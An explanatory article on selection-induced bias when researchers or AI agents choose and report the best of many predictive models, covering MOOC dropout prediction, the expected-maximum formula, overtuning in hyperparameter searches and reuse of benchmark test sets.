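# Choosing and reporting the best of thousands of predictive models: multiple comparisons and Bayesian equivalence testing

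## What choosing the best of many models involves

In machine learning, model selection means training several predictive models for one task, scoring each on data held out from training, and picking one to use or report. A predictive model is a rule that a computer derives from past cases and applies to the known facts about a new case to guess something unknown. Banks use such models to guess which borrowers will default. Training one model often takes little computing, so researchers rarely train only one. Many train hundreds or thousands and publish the highest score, although every score is partly luck and the highest of many tends to be luckier than the rest.

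### The parts of a model

One example is choosing a model to predict who will drop out of a massive open online course (MOOC). Anyone can sign up for a MOOC, and most people who do leave early. Taylor, Veeramachaneni and O'Reilly (2014), in *Likely to stop?*, studied a circuits course from autumn 2012 in which 154,763 people registered and 7,157 earned a certificate. An instructor who knew which students were about to leave could write to them beforehand. Gardner and Brooks (2018), in *Dropout Model Evaluation in MOOCs*, describe the task as finding the best of k methods for predicting who drops out next, given all the data recorded about the learners so far.

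The raw record is a log of clicks, forum posts and quiz submissions, which most algorithms cannot use directly. The researcher first turns it into features, which are numbers that describe each student, such as days active this week, average quiz score, and hours between submitting a quiz and its deadline. A feature set is a particular collection of features. *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (2026), a more recent dropout study, computes 28 features for each of 34,303 student-course pairs, including the longest gap in a student's activity and the share of time spent on videos.

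The researcher also has to define dropping out. Taylor and colleagues count a student as dropping out in the week after their last submission, while Gardner and Brooks count any activity as staying. A student who keeps watching lectures but submits nothing is therefore a dropout only under the first definition, so scores from the two studies do not belong in one ranking.

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns a table of features and known outcomes into a model. Logistic regression, for example, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability of dropping out. The weights are parameters, which the algorithm finds from the data. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree or the strength of the penalty that keeps the weights in a logistic regression small. Different settings generally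 produce different models from the same data.

### How candidates multiply

A candidate model is one combination of feature set, algorithm and hyperparameter setting that the researcher has trained and scored. The number of combinations grows quickly. In *Evaluating Predictive Models of Student Success*, Gardner and Brooks (2018) considered five common algorithms and a handful of settings for each.

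| Algorithm | How it predicts | What the researchers varied | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification tree | A chain of yes/no questions about the features | Penalty on the size of the tree | 4 |
| Logistic regression | A weighted sum turned into a probability | Penalty on large weights | 5 |
| Adaboost | A weighted vote of many small trees, each trained to mend the errors of earlier ones | Number of rounds | 6 |
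| Support vector machine | The boundary that best separates the two groups | Cost of putting a case on the wrong side | 5 |
| Naive Bayes | Evidence from each feature, combined as if the features were unrelated | Smoothing, and the assumed shape of each feature's distribution | 4 |

The two researchers ran each of these 24 settings on four feature sets (clicks, forum posts, assignments, and all three together), which gave 96 candidates. This is a modest search. If each of 28 features can be included or left out, there are more than 268 million possible feature sets before anyone picks an algorithm.

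The number of pairwise comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of candidate models. Each of k candidates can be compared with k − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. That makes 4,560 pairs for 96 candidates and 499,500 for 1,000.

Taylor and colleagues built over 10,000 models, but only models for the same prediction problem compete with each other. If all of them had competed for one job, there would have been roughly 50 million pairs to compare. The researchers predicted from each week of the course to each later week, which gives 91 problems over 14 weeks, and did so for four groups of learners, which gives 364 in total. The size of each comparison therefore depends on how many models were built for that problem, which the total alone doesn't show.

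Software now does much of this searching. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, describe hyperparameter optimisation as trying one setting after another and keeping the one with the lowest estimated error so far. AI agents have begun to run whole experiments in the same way. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent edits the code, trains briefly and keeps the change only if the score improves, and *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports more than 150 experiments in three weeks on one production system.

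### Scores, and the data behind them

The simplest score is accuracy, the fraction of predictions that are correct. A useless model can have high accuracy when one outcome is much more common than the other. In the circuits course, predicting that no registrant would earn a certificate would have been right about 95% of the time, but it would not have helped the instructor identify who would earn one.

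Dropout researchers therefore often report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Most models give each student a probability of dropping out, and students above a chosen threshold count as at risk. The curve plots the share of true dropouts caught against the share of other students wrongly flagged as that threshold changes. According to *Classification*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, the area is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1.0 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Taylor and colleagues reached about 0.7 when they used only the first week to predict who would last to the end of the course, so their model correctly ordered about seven in ten pairs of one stayer and one leaver.

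Interpreting a model's score requires knowing which data produced it. *Cross-validation*, a page in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, points out that a model that merely repeated the answers it had seen would score perfectly on them but predict nothing useful. Researchers therefore split their data into training, validation and test sets. The algorithm learns its parameters from the training data, and the researcher chooses the candidate with the highest score on the validation data. The test data play no part in training or choosing, and the researcher uses them to score the chosen model once the choice is final. If the researcher adjusts the model after seeing the test score, the test data have become validation data.

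Splitting the data three ways leaves fewer cases for training, and the result can depend on which cases land in which part. Cross-validation eases both problems. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into k equal parts, or folds, trains the model on all but one, scores it on the one left out, and repeats until each fold has been left out once. With 500 students and five folds, the researcher trains on 400 students and scores on 100 in each round, and the candidate's validation score is the average of the five results.

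Repeated cross-validation shuffles the students and repeats the procedure with new folds. Gardner and Brooks used two folds and five repetitions, so every candidate had ten scores on each course. Those scores are not independent, because they come from the same students split differently. In the five-fold example, any two of the training sets share 300 of their 400 students. The researcher still needs a separate test set at the end, because the cross-validated scores were used to choose the model.

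### Why every score carries noise

A model's true accuracy is the share of correct predictions it would make across all the students it could be applied to. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they measure accuracy on a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different number. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the score across repeated samples of the same size.

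For accuracy the standard error has a short formula. Each prediction is either right, with probability p, or wrong, so the number of correct predictions among n cases follows a binomial distribution with variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n to get a proportion divides the variance by n², and the square root of the result is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

In practice, researchers substitute the observed accuracy for p. With a true accuracy of 0.80 and 2,000 validation cases, the standard error is √(0.16 / 2,000), or about 0.009. About 95% of samples would give an observed accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, or between 0.782 and 0.818. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

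Suppose a researcher trains 1,000 candidate models, each with a true accuracy of exactly 0.80, and scores them on 2,000 validation cases. The scores will still differ by chance, so the researcher will see a ranking even though no model is more accurate than another. The highest score will almost certainly be above 0.80.

The formula covers only the chance variation from which cases landed in the validation data. Training adds more, because a different sample of training students gives a different model, and a different random starting point does too for many algorithms. AUC has a more complicated formula, but an AUC from a finite sample is noisy for the same reasons.

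### Three questions that reports run together

A sentence like "the best model reached an accuracy of 0.83" involves three questions that need different evidence.

Judging how good the chosen model is means estimating how often its predictions will be correct for new students. Lecture notes from Johns Hopkins call this model assessment and distinguish it from model selection, which is choosing among competing models.

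Whether one model is better than the others depends on the differences between them, and a set of scores can get those differences right even if every score is wrong. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, gives the example of three models with accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. If a flaw in the procedure lowered every score by ten points, the order would be the same and the researcher would still choose correctly, but reporting 65% as the best model's accuracy would be badly wrong. The ranking stays correct only because the error is the same for every model. Luck affects models' scores unequally, and picking the highest score favours models that had more good luck, so a large search can both overstate the winner's accuracy and put the wrong model first.

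Accuracy is one of several considerations in choosing which model to use. Gardner and Brooks also mention computing speed, robustness when data are missing, and whether people can interpret the model. Suppose a single decision tree has an accuracy of 0.803 on 2,000 students and a vote of 500 trees has an accuracy of 0.806, a difference of six students. A college that has to explain to a student why she received a warning might reasonably choose the single tree, even if the larger model really is better by that much. Choosing this way requires a judgement about how small a difference is too small to matter, which more data cannot settle.

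### Null hypothesis tests, priors and posteriors

Statisticians have two main ways to draw conclusions about a difference from noisy scores, and one example can illustrate both. A man says he can tell bottled water from tap water. His sister pours ten glasses, tossing a coin for each to choose the water, and he identifies eight correctly.

A null hypothesis test starts by assuming that there is no effect, which here means that he is guessing and has an even chance of being right on each glass. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if that assumption is true. A guesser gets eight or more out of ten with probability 56/1,024, or about 0.055. Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so they would not reject it here. The p-value is not the probability that he is guessing. When researchers compare models, the null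 hypothesis is usually that the models perform equally well.

A prior is a probability distribution that describes an unknown quantity before the data come in. Perhaps the sister believes that one person in five can taste the difference, that these people name the right water 80% of the time, and that everyone else guesses. Her prior probability that her brother can taste the difference is then 0.20.

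The posterior is the distribution after seeing the data. Bayes' rule produces it by weighting the prior probability of each possibility by how probable that possibility made the result. A person with the gift gets exactly eight right with probability 0.302 and a guesser does so with probability 0.044, so the posterior probability that the brother has the gift is (0.20 × 0.302) / (0.20 × 0.302 + 0.80 × 0.044), or about 0.63. A sceptic with a prior of 0.01 would have a posterior of about 0.06 after the same ten glasses. With two models, the unknown is the true difference in their performance, which can take any value in a range, so the prior and the posterior are curves over that range. The posterior curve gives the probability that the difference is larger than any given size.

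## How much the winning score overstates performance

In the example of 1,000 candidates that all have a true accuracy of 0.80, the highest score on 2,000 validation cases will be about 0.829. The extra 0.029 comes from picking the highest score, not from a mistake in the data or the code. A researcher can estimate it in advance from the number of candidates and the standard error.

### Why the highest score is too high

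If the researcher picks a candidate before seeing any scores, its score is about as likely to overstate its performance as to understate it, and the chance error averages out to zero over many samples.

Picking a candidate after seeing the scores makes it more likely that the chosen score overstates performance. Suppose two candidates are equally good, and their scores have independent errors, each about as likely to be too high as too low. The candidate with the higher score is the one with the more favorable error, so its score is too low only if both scores are, which happens about a quarter of the time. With ten equally good candidates, all ten scores are too low about once in 1,024 samples.

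Selection-induced bias is the amount by which the winning model's validation score exceeds its true performance because the researcher picked the model with the highest score. Economists who study auctions call the same effect the winner's curse, since the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name in decision analysis.

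Putting an ordinary confidence interval around the winner's score doesn't solve the problem. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated 2,000 datasets, picked the highest-scoring candidate in each and computed the usual 90% interval for it. Only 0.85% of the intervals contained the winner's true value when the candidates did not really differ, compared with 88.8% when there were strong real differences.

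### The expected maximum

The errors in accuracy over 2,000 cases follow a roughly normal distribution. Dividing each error by the standard error turns it into a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For equally good candidates with independent errors, this gives

expected excess of the winner = SE × m(K)

where K is the number of candidates and m(K) is the average value of the largest of K standard normal draws.

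The probability that all K draws are below x is Φ(x)^K, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw is below x. This gives the distribution of the maximum, and m(K) is its mean. The mean has no simple exact formula but can be calculated numerically, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a table of values for up to 200 draws. For larger numbers, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln K) + 0.942)⁴, which they fitted for up to 100 million draws.

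The statistician Gunnar Blom proposed another approximation:

m(K) ≈ Φ⁻¹( (K − α) / (K − 2α + 1) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a standard normal value, and α is a constant, which Blom set to 0.375. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use 0.5 to be cautious, which simplifies the formula to Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2K)) and gives slightly high answers. The table compares this version with the true values and shows the winner's average score if every candidate had a true accuracy of 0.80.

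| Candidates | Expected maximum | Blom's approximation, α = 0.5 | Winner's average score on 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.805 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.64 | 0.814 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.58 | 0.822 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.29 | 0.829 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.89 | 0.834 |

Writers often quote √(2 ln K) instead. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this formula is accurate only for large K. With four candidates it gives 1.67, but the true value is 1.03. Even with 1,000 candidates it gives 3.72, about 15% too high.

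In the 1,000-candidate row, the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy by about 0.029, which is the standard error of 0.0089 times 3.24. The winner therefore gets about 1,658 of the 2,000 cases right, whereas a model with its true accuracy of 0.80 would average 1,600. The usual 95% interval around the winner's score runs from 0.812 to 0.845 and excludes 0.80.

### What changes the size of the bias

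The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 10,000 multiplies the expected maximum by only 2.5, and doubling the search from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the excess from 0.029 to about 0.031. Most of the excess comes from the first few dozen candidates, so cutting a search from 1,000 to 500 reduces it only slightly.

The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of validation cases, because the standard error is. With 20,000 cases, the standard error is 0.0028 and the bias is about 0.009. Expanding a search from 10 candidates to 10,000 would require a little over six times as many validation cases to keep the bias the same.

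These figures assume that the candidates' errors are independent. The errors usually aren't, because researchers generally score all the candidates on the same cases, some of which are hard for every model. According to the manual for loo, a model-comparison package from the Bayesian software project Stan, this is why the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is smaller than the standard error of either model's own score.

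Correlated errors reduce the bias. If every pair of candidates has errors with correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a part that all the candidates share, with variance ρ × SE², and a part of the candidate's own, with variance (1 − ρ) × SE². The shared part moves every score up or down together, so it has no influence on which candidate wins, and it averages zero. Only the candidate's own part contributes to the bias:

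expected excess of the winner = SE × √(1 − ρ) × m(K)

With a correlation of 0.8, the winner's excess among 1,000 candidates is 0.0089 × 0.447 × 3.24, or about 0.013, so the winner scores about 0.813. At this correlation, one of any two models is right and the other wrong on about 128 of the 2,000 cases, compared with 640 if their errors were independent. Hyperparameter searches often produce pairs that rarely disagree, because neighbouring penalty settings give nearly the same model. A search with 100 distinct models and ten near-copies of each has a bias closer to that of 100 candidates than of 1,000.

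Real differences between candidates also reduce the bias, because then the winner partly wins on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their earlier simulations, confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the alternatives move apart. If the true performances follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s and the errors are independent, the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + SE²). The winner's score is m(K) times this above the average. On average only a fraction s² / (s² + SE²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck:

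expected excess of the winner = m(K) × SE² / √(s² + SE²)

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the same result in a slightly different form. In a variation on the example where the true accuracies are centred on 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the winner scores about 0.843 on average and has a true accuracy of about 0.824, so the excess is 0.019 instead of 0.029. Shrinkage means pulling a score back towards the group average by the right fraction, and hierarchical models do this for a whole pool of candidates.

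Extra data also reduces the bias faster when the candidates really differ. When they are equally good, the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, but when the real differences are much larger than the noise, it is inversely proportional to the number of cases. Hu and Tang's results fall between the two. They had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping the best of four rewrites whenever it beat the current instruction on a small set of selection items. After 11 to 20 rounds, the gain on the selection items exceeded the gain on held-out items by 13.6 percentage points with 16 selection items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. Using 16 times as many items cut the bias by a factor of eight, compared with the factor of four that the square-root formula predicts. The comparison is loose because the loop reused the same items in every round,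 while the formulas describe a single choice.

### The bias in simulated regressions

McLatchie and Vehtari measured the bias in regressions where they knew the truth. They scored each model by leaving out one case at a time, training the model on the rest, and taking the logarithm of the probability it gave to that case's outcome. The sum of these logarithms is the leave-one-out cross-validation estimate of the expected log predictive density, or elpd, and a higher value is better.

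Each simulated dataset had 100 cases and random predictors, at most one of which affected the outcome. The baseline model used no predictors, and each of the other candidates used just one. The researchers picked the candidate with the highest cross-validated score and then scored it on fresh test data. They varied the total number of models from 2 to 100 and the strength of the one real predictor.

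The bias was negligible with two models and grew with the number of models. With 100 models, choosing by cross-validated score was unsafe until the real predictor's coefficient reached about 0.3, which in this setup meant it explained about 9% of the variation in the outcome. Above that, the model with the real predictor consistently scored best and the bias shrank towards zero.

McLatchie and Vehtari call a bias negligible when it is small compared with the standard error of the score, but they set no formal threshold. For two models, their rule of thumb is that an elpd difference above 4 is large enough to choose between them safely.

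### Estimating the bias from the scores

The formulas above need the standard error and the correlation between errors, and the correlation is hard to pin down for a large pool. McLatchie and Vehtari avoid the problem by estimating the noise from the spread of the scores themselves:

1. Choose a baseline and subtract its score from every candidate's score. In their example with real data, the baseline is the model with the median score.
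2. Take the differences at or above the median and fit a half-normal distribution to them, which is the right-hand half of a normal curve. The estimated spread is σ̂ = √( (2/K) × Σ(dᵢ − m)² ), where m is the median difference and the sum covers only the upper half.
3. Multiply σ̂ by the expected maximum from Blom's formula. The result is the lead that the best candidate would have, on average, if none were really better than the baseline.
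4. If the best candidate's actual lead is smaller than this, treat the lead as possible luck.

The procedure uses only the upper half of the differences because they tend to be skewed and the upper tail determines the maximum. It takes seconds, since it only uses scores that the researcher already has. Subtracting the baseline also removes any error that all the candidates share. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the 1,000 scores have a spread of about 0.004 and the threshold is 0.013, which is correct.

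In simulations with no real predictor, the threshold closely matched the best model's lead, averaged over 100 repetitions, at each number of models. The paper also applies the threshold to ten models of whether cash grants to mothers affect infants' brain activity. One model was clearly above the threshold and another was close to it. The paper suggests averaging those two if selection bias is a concern.

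The threshold is less strict than a conventional significance test because it is the average of the best lead that luck produces, and the best lead often exceeds that average. With Blom's formula, each of K equally good candidates has a 1/(2K) chance of passing. If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 1/(2K))^K, or about 39% for 1,000 candidates. McLatchie and Vehtari suggest replacing the hard cut-off with a probability as future work.

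To correct the winning score, they estimate the bias as 1.5 times the threshold. They add the extra half because, in leave-one-out cross-validation, a sample that gives a model a flattering score also tends to train a slightly worse model. The evidence for this is thin. It rests on a correlation of about −0.8 in one example from another paper, and their appendix matches a multiplier of 1.5 to a correlation of −0.5. They present 1.5 as a compromise and repeat their simulations with 1 and 2. The multiplier does not suit the 1,000 candidates with a true accuracy of 0.80, because their true performance is fixed. It would subtract about 0.044 when the bias is 0.029.

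The method assumes that the differences are independent draws from one distribution that, at least above zero, resembles a normal curve centred on zero. The authors list several ways this can fail. Models that make similar predictions have correlated scores, and the correction was slightly too small in some of the authors' simulations of such cases. Adding a useless predictor usually makes a model a little worse, so the true centre may be slightly below zero. The upper tail can also be heavier than a normal curve's.

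They check for a heavy tail by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a family of curves for extreme values, to the largest differences. The distribution's shape parameter, k, indicates how heavy the tail is. If k is too large, the variance may be infinite and the half-normal fit is unreliable, so they advise nested cross-validation or the bootstrap instead. The check needs at least ten models.

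The fit also can't distinguish noise from real differences spread across the whole pool. In the variation where true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.01, the scores have a spread of 0.0134 and the threshold is 0.044. The winner's average lead of 0.043 falls just short, so the method doesn't rule out luck, even though the winner is about 0.024 better than a typical candidate. The method works better when most candidates are about equally good and a few might stand out, as in the search for one useful predictor among many useless ones.

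The loo package has included a version of this check since February 2024, according to Stan's *loo 2.10.1* (2026). In version 2.9.0, whose code is in Debian's *loo_compare.R*, the check runs only when there are more than 11 models, and it always uses the median model as the baseline. If the best lead is below the threshold, the package warns that the difference may be due to chance. Its documentation then recommends combining the models' predictions, or fitting smaller models to the predictions of one large reference model, instead of picking a winner. The researcher has to run the Pareto check on the differences separately, because the function does not include it.

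### How the bias compounds in stepwise selection

Forward search is a common way to choose features. The researcher starts with no predictors, tries each one alone, and keeps the one that improves the score most. The researcher then tries adding each remaining predictor to those already chosen, keeps the best again, and repeats, so each choice depends on the earlier ones.

Suppose that 100 predictors are all useless and that the apparent gain from adding each one is an independent normal draw with mean zero, regardless of which others are in the model. Forward search first adds the predictor with the largest apparent gain, which averages about 2.5 standard deviations, then the one with the second largest, and so on. After five steps the apparent gains add up to about 10 standard deviations, although the true gain is zero.

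The overstatement often appears as a bulge on a plot of score against number of predictors. The cross-validated score rises above the full model's and then comes back down, while the score on fresh data has already levelled off or begun to fall. McLatchie and Vehtari correct the gain at each step separately. If it is smaller than the luck threshold for that step, they subtract 1.5 times the threshold. They then add up the corrected gains.

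On simulated data with 100 predictors, of which 15 mattered, the corrected curve levelled off close to where the test score did. With only 100 cases the correction was too small, and with more than 400 cases there was little bias to correct. On four real datasets the corrected scores mostly stayed at or below the score of a reference model containing all the predictors, though the correction was too large on the dataset of sonar readings. Stopping where the corrected score peaked gave better predictions and took less computing than stopping at the top of the bulge. Two of the searches needed about 900 model fits to reach the bulge.

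### An inflated score and a worse choice

Selection-induced bias is an error in the reported score. Regret, the usual measure of a bad choice, is the true performance of the best available candidate minus that of the chosen one.

With 1,000 candidates of equal accuracy, the winner's score is 0.029 too high, but the regret is zero because every choice is equally good. In the variation with real differences, the bias is smaller, at 0.019, but the regret is larger. The winner's true accuracy averages 0.824 and the best candidate's averages 0.832, so the regret is about 0.008. Choosing the top scorer is still much better than choosing at random, which would average 0.80.

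In McLatchie and Vehtari's regressions with 100 models and a weak predictor, the winner's score was also badly inflated, but its performance on new data was only negligibly worse than that of the best available model. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, similarly notes that picking the best treatment gives zero regret even if the estimate of its effect is wrong.

The inflated score can do harm when someone relies on it. Suppose a college will adopt a dropout model only if its accuracy is at least 0.82, or a published model already has an accuracy of 0.81. If the winning model scores 0.829 but its true accuracy is 0.80, it will wrongly appear to meet the college's requirement and to beat the published model. Choosing it to replace a model with an accuracy of 0.75 would still be a good decision, although the expected improvement would be overstated.

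A wrong choice and a badly inflated score tend to occur together, because a weaker candidate can only win by being unusually lucky. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a pool in which one candidate was four standard errors better than all the others, which were equal. The usual 90% interval contained the winner's true value 93.6% of the time when the best candidate won, and never when another candidate won.

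## What real searches show

A simulation can show that a lucky candidate sometimes beats a better one, but not how often this happens in practice. Measuring that requires logs of whole searches in which every setting has both a validation score and a score on data the search never used. Most projects don't produce these logs, because researchers usually score only the winner on the test data. Schneider and colleagues found seven public collections of tuning runs with both scores and reanalysed them.

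### Overtuning in published tuning runs

In a tuning run, the incumbent is the setting with the lowest validation error so far. A new incumbent always has a lower validation error than the one it replaces, but its true error may be higher. Schneider and colleagues define overtuning as the resulting loss:

overtuning = true error of the current incumbent − lowest true error of any incumbent so far

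To compare different tasks, they divide this by the most that the search ever gained:

relative overtuning = overtuning / (true error of the first setting − lowest true error of any incumbent so far)

Suppose the first setting has a true error of 0.25, a later incumbent has 0.20, and the search ends on one with 0.22. Overtuning is 0.02 and relative overtuning is 0.02 / 0.05, or 0.4, so the search lost 40% of the improvement it had made. A relative overtuning of 1.0 means the final setting is only as good as the first, which is often the software's default, and a higher value means it is worse.

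A search can produce a badly inflated score without overtuning. If tuning lowers the validation error from 0.30 to 0.20 and the true error from 0.40 to 0.35, both validation errors are too low, but the search still ended with the better setting.

About 60% of the runs had no overtuning. Relative overtuning was below 0.1 in 70% of runs and below 1.0 in 90%. The remaining runs, about 10%, ended with a worse model than they started with.

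These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent improved on the first setting's test performance by at least 0.001. Relative overtuning is unstable in those runs because its denominator is close to zero. For example, a search that gains 0.0005 and then loses 0.001 has a relative overtuning of 2, although neither change matters. The 10% is equivalent to about 6% of all runs. The true share of harmful searches is somewhat higher, because the excluded runs include every search in which all the later incumbents were worse than the first setting.

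The test errors, however, are also estimates from limited data, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. This can make overtuning look larger than it is, so some of the smaller overtuning values are probably noise.

Overtuning also varied a lot between collections. FCNet, a set of runs on small neural networks, had almost none. In two others, TabRepo and a 2024 experiment by Nagler, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, more than half of the runs had some overtuning, and more than 15% ended with a setting worse than the first one tried.

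### Which searches lose the most

Schneider and colleagues used the 2024 experiment to look for causes because it covered every combination of four algorithms, three metrics, three data sizes and four ways of splitting the data. Each combination ran ten times on each of ten datasets, for a total of 14,400 searches. Each search tried 500 random settings, and the test scores came from an outer test set of 5,000 cases.

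They fitted a regression to predict whether a search has any overtuning at a given point. The table converts its coefficients into odds, the probability of overtuning divided by the probability of no overtuning. The baseline is an elastic net (a linear model with penalties on its weights), scored by accuracy on a single holdout set containing 20% of 500 cases.

| Change from the baseline | Odds of overtuning multiplied by |
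|---|---|
| Neural network instead of elastic net | 3.3 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) instead of elastic net | 3.8 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) instead of elastic net | 5.0 |
| AUC instead of accuracy | 2.1 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | 1.2 |
| Five random holdout sets instead of one | 0.77 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 0.75 |
| 5-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 0.62 |
| 1,000 cases instead of 500 | 0.76 |
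| 5,000 cases instead of 500 | 0.53 |

Overtuning was more common with AUC and log loss, which penalises confident wrong probabilities, than with accuracy, but the relative loss was smaller when overtuning occurred. The regression has no interaction terms, so each figure is an average over the other conditions and doesn't show, for example, whether repeated cross-validation helps CatBoost more than it helps the elastic net.

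The odds of overtuning rise as the search gets longer, then level off. On the fitted curve, they are about 1.7 times as high after 250 settings as after 50, and nearly the same after 500 as after 250. This is consistent with the slow growth of the expected maximum. The small decline after the curve's peak at about 380 settings may not be real, because a quadratic curve has to turn down after its peak.

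Separate regressions estimate that, after all 500 settings in the baseline case, the winner's validation score was too good by about 0.030 and the winner was about 0.011 worse than the best setting tried. Repeated cross-validation reduced these figures by 0.028 and 0.007 on average, and using 5,000 cases reduced them by 0.026 and 0.010. Repeated cross-validation requires 25 model fits per setting instead of one, or 12,500 for a search of this length.

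Scoring each candidate on a fresh random split, instead of using the same split throughout, made overtuning slightly more likely across the whole experiment. With AUC and a single holdout set, however, the chosen settings scored about 0.006 higher on test data, even though their validation scores were inflated by a further 0.055. A researcher could reasonably choose a model this way, but its validation score would be too optimistic to publish.

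### When the search learns from its own scores

Random search picks each setting without looking at earlier results. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to decide what to try next. It usually finds good settings sooner, but it can favour settings that happen to suit the particular validation cases.

Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, separated the two sources of error. Selection-based overfitting comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores, and adaptive overfitting comes from using those scores to choose which settings to try next. They ran both kinds of search on 64 datasets, with 250 settings per search and 100 repetitions. For larger datasets, they used 1,000 training cases and 500 validation cases. They also scored every setting on the test data, including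 those the search rejected.

To isolate the adaptive part, they averaged the gap between validation and test scores over all the settings proposed at the same step. Picking the winner can't affect this average, so it should stay near zero for random search. If the average climbs from step to step, the search is adapting to the validation set.

After a strict correction for the number of tests, the overestimate in scores rose with Bayesian optimisation on 25 of the 29 datasets with two classes, 16 of the 19 with more than two, and 3 of the 16 with a numeric outcome. On the paper's main example, a dataset of census records, settings proposed near the end of the search scored about 0.8 percentage points too high on average.

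The gap for the final chosen setting was larger because it includes both effects. Bayesian optimisation with a single validation set overstated accuracy by an average of 3.3 points on two-class datasets and 2.9 on the others, with a median of 2.3 in both groups. Ten-fold cross-validation, tried on only four datasets, still left an average gap of 1.8 points.

The gap on the census data was 2.2 points. For 250 equally good settings with independent errors and accuracy near 0.85, the order-statistics formula predicts a gap of about 4.5 points. The smaller gap makes sense because many of the settings were clearly worse than the best ones, and similar settings tend to get the same cases wrong.

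More validation data reduced the overstatement in the winner's validation score more for random search than for Bayesian optimisation. The overstatement from Bayesian optimisation was about 1.1 times that from random search with 100 validation cases and 3.3 times with 5,000. The formulas for a single choice among fixed candidates are therefore too optimistic for an adaptive search on a large validation set. This is a reason to distrust the validation score from Bayesian optimisation but not to avoid the method, which still found models that did better on the test data.

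### Why heavily reused test sets have held up

Cawley and Talbot's 2010 paper made the risk of overfitting in model selection well known. As Schneider and colleagues summarise it, Cawley and Talbot used synthetic data to show that the validation score can keep improving while performance on new data gets worse. Their evidence from real data was more limited and came from comparing a simple and a more flexible version of one method. The flexible version could do better in validation but worse on the test data. They recommended nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole search inside each outer fold.

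The largest study of public benchmarks found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though thousands of researchers have used such benchmarks for years to decide what to try next. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. Contestants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data, while the final ranking uses another part only once. The study looked for overfitting by comparing the scores on the two parts.

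Recht and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 by building new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) recount in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, accuracy fell noticeably on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over to the new ones.

These findings are compatible with the tuning studies. Much of the difference comes from the size of the held-back data, because selection-induced bias shrinks as the standard error does. In the smallest searches that Schneider and colleagues analysed, a 20% holdout from 500 cases left 100 validation cases, which gives a standard error of 0.04 at an accuracy of 0.80. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, which gives a standard error of 0.004 at the same accuracy.

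Correlated errors also help limit overfitting to the test set. Mania and colleagues argued in 2019 that models in realistic use make largely the same predictions. Bertran and colleagues similarly argue that a winning approach usually consists of a few familiar choices, which can't hold much information about the quirks of one test set.

The studies also measure different things. Published scores can be too high while the ranking stays correct, as in Raschka's example. Roelofs and colleagues attributed poor performance on new data more to differences between the datasets than to reuse of the test set. The ImageNet results give little reassurance to a researcher who tunes boosted trees on data from 500 students with a single holdout set.

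Researchers also don't always know how many candidates they have compared. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that users often try several ways of preparing the data, such as different treatments of missing values, without realising that this is also tuning. These trials then go unreported, so the published count of candidates is too low.

### Searches run by AI agents

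MLE-bench is a common test of how well AI agents can run a search on their own. It turns 75 Kaggle competitions into an offline benchmark by splitting each competition's training data into a new training set and a hidden test set (*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, 2026). Agents submit predictions for the hidden set, and the benchmark compares their scores with the human leaderboard.

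In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) found that the share of runs earning a medal on this benchmark would have risen by 9 to 13 percentage points if the agents had submitted the candidate with the best test score instead of the one with the best validation score. This is an upper limit on the gain from better selection, because the highest test score is also partly luck.

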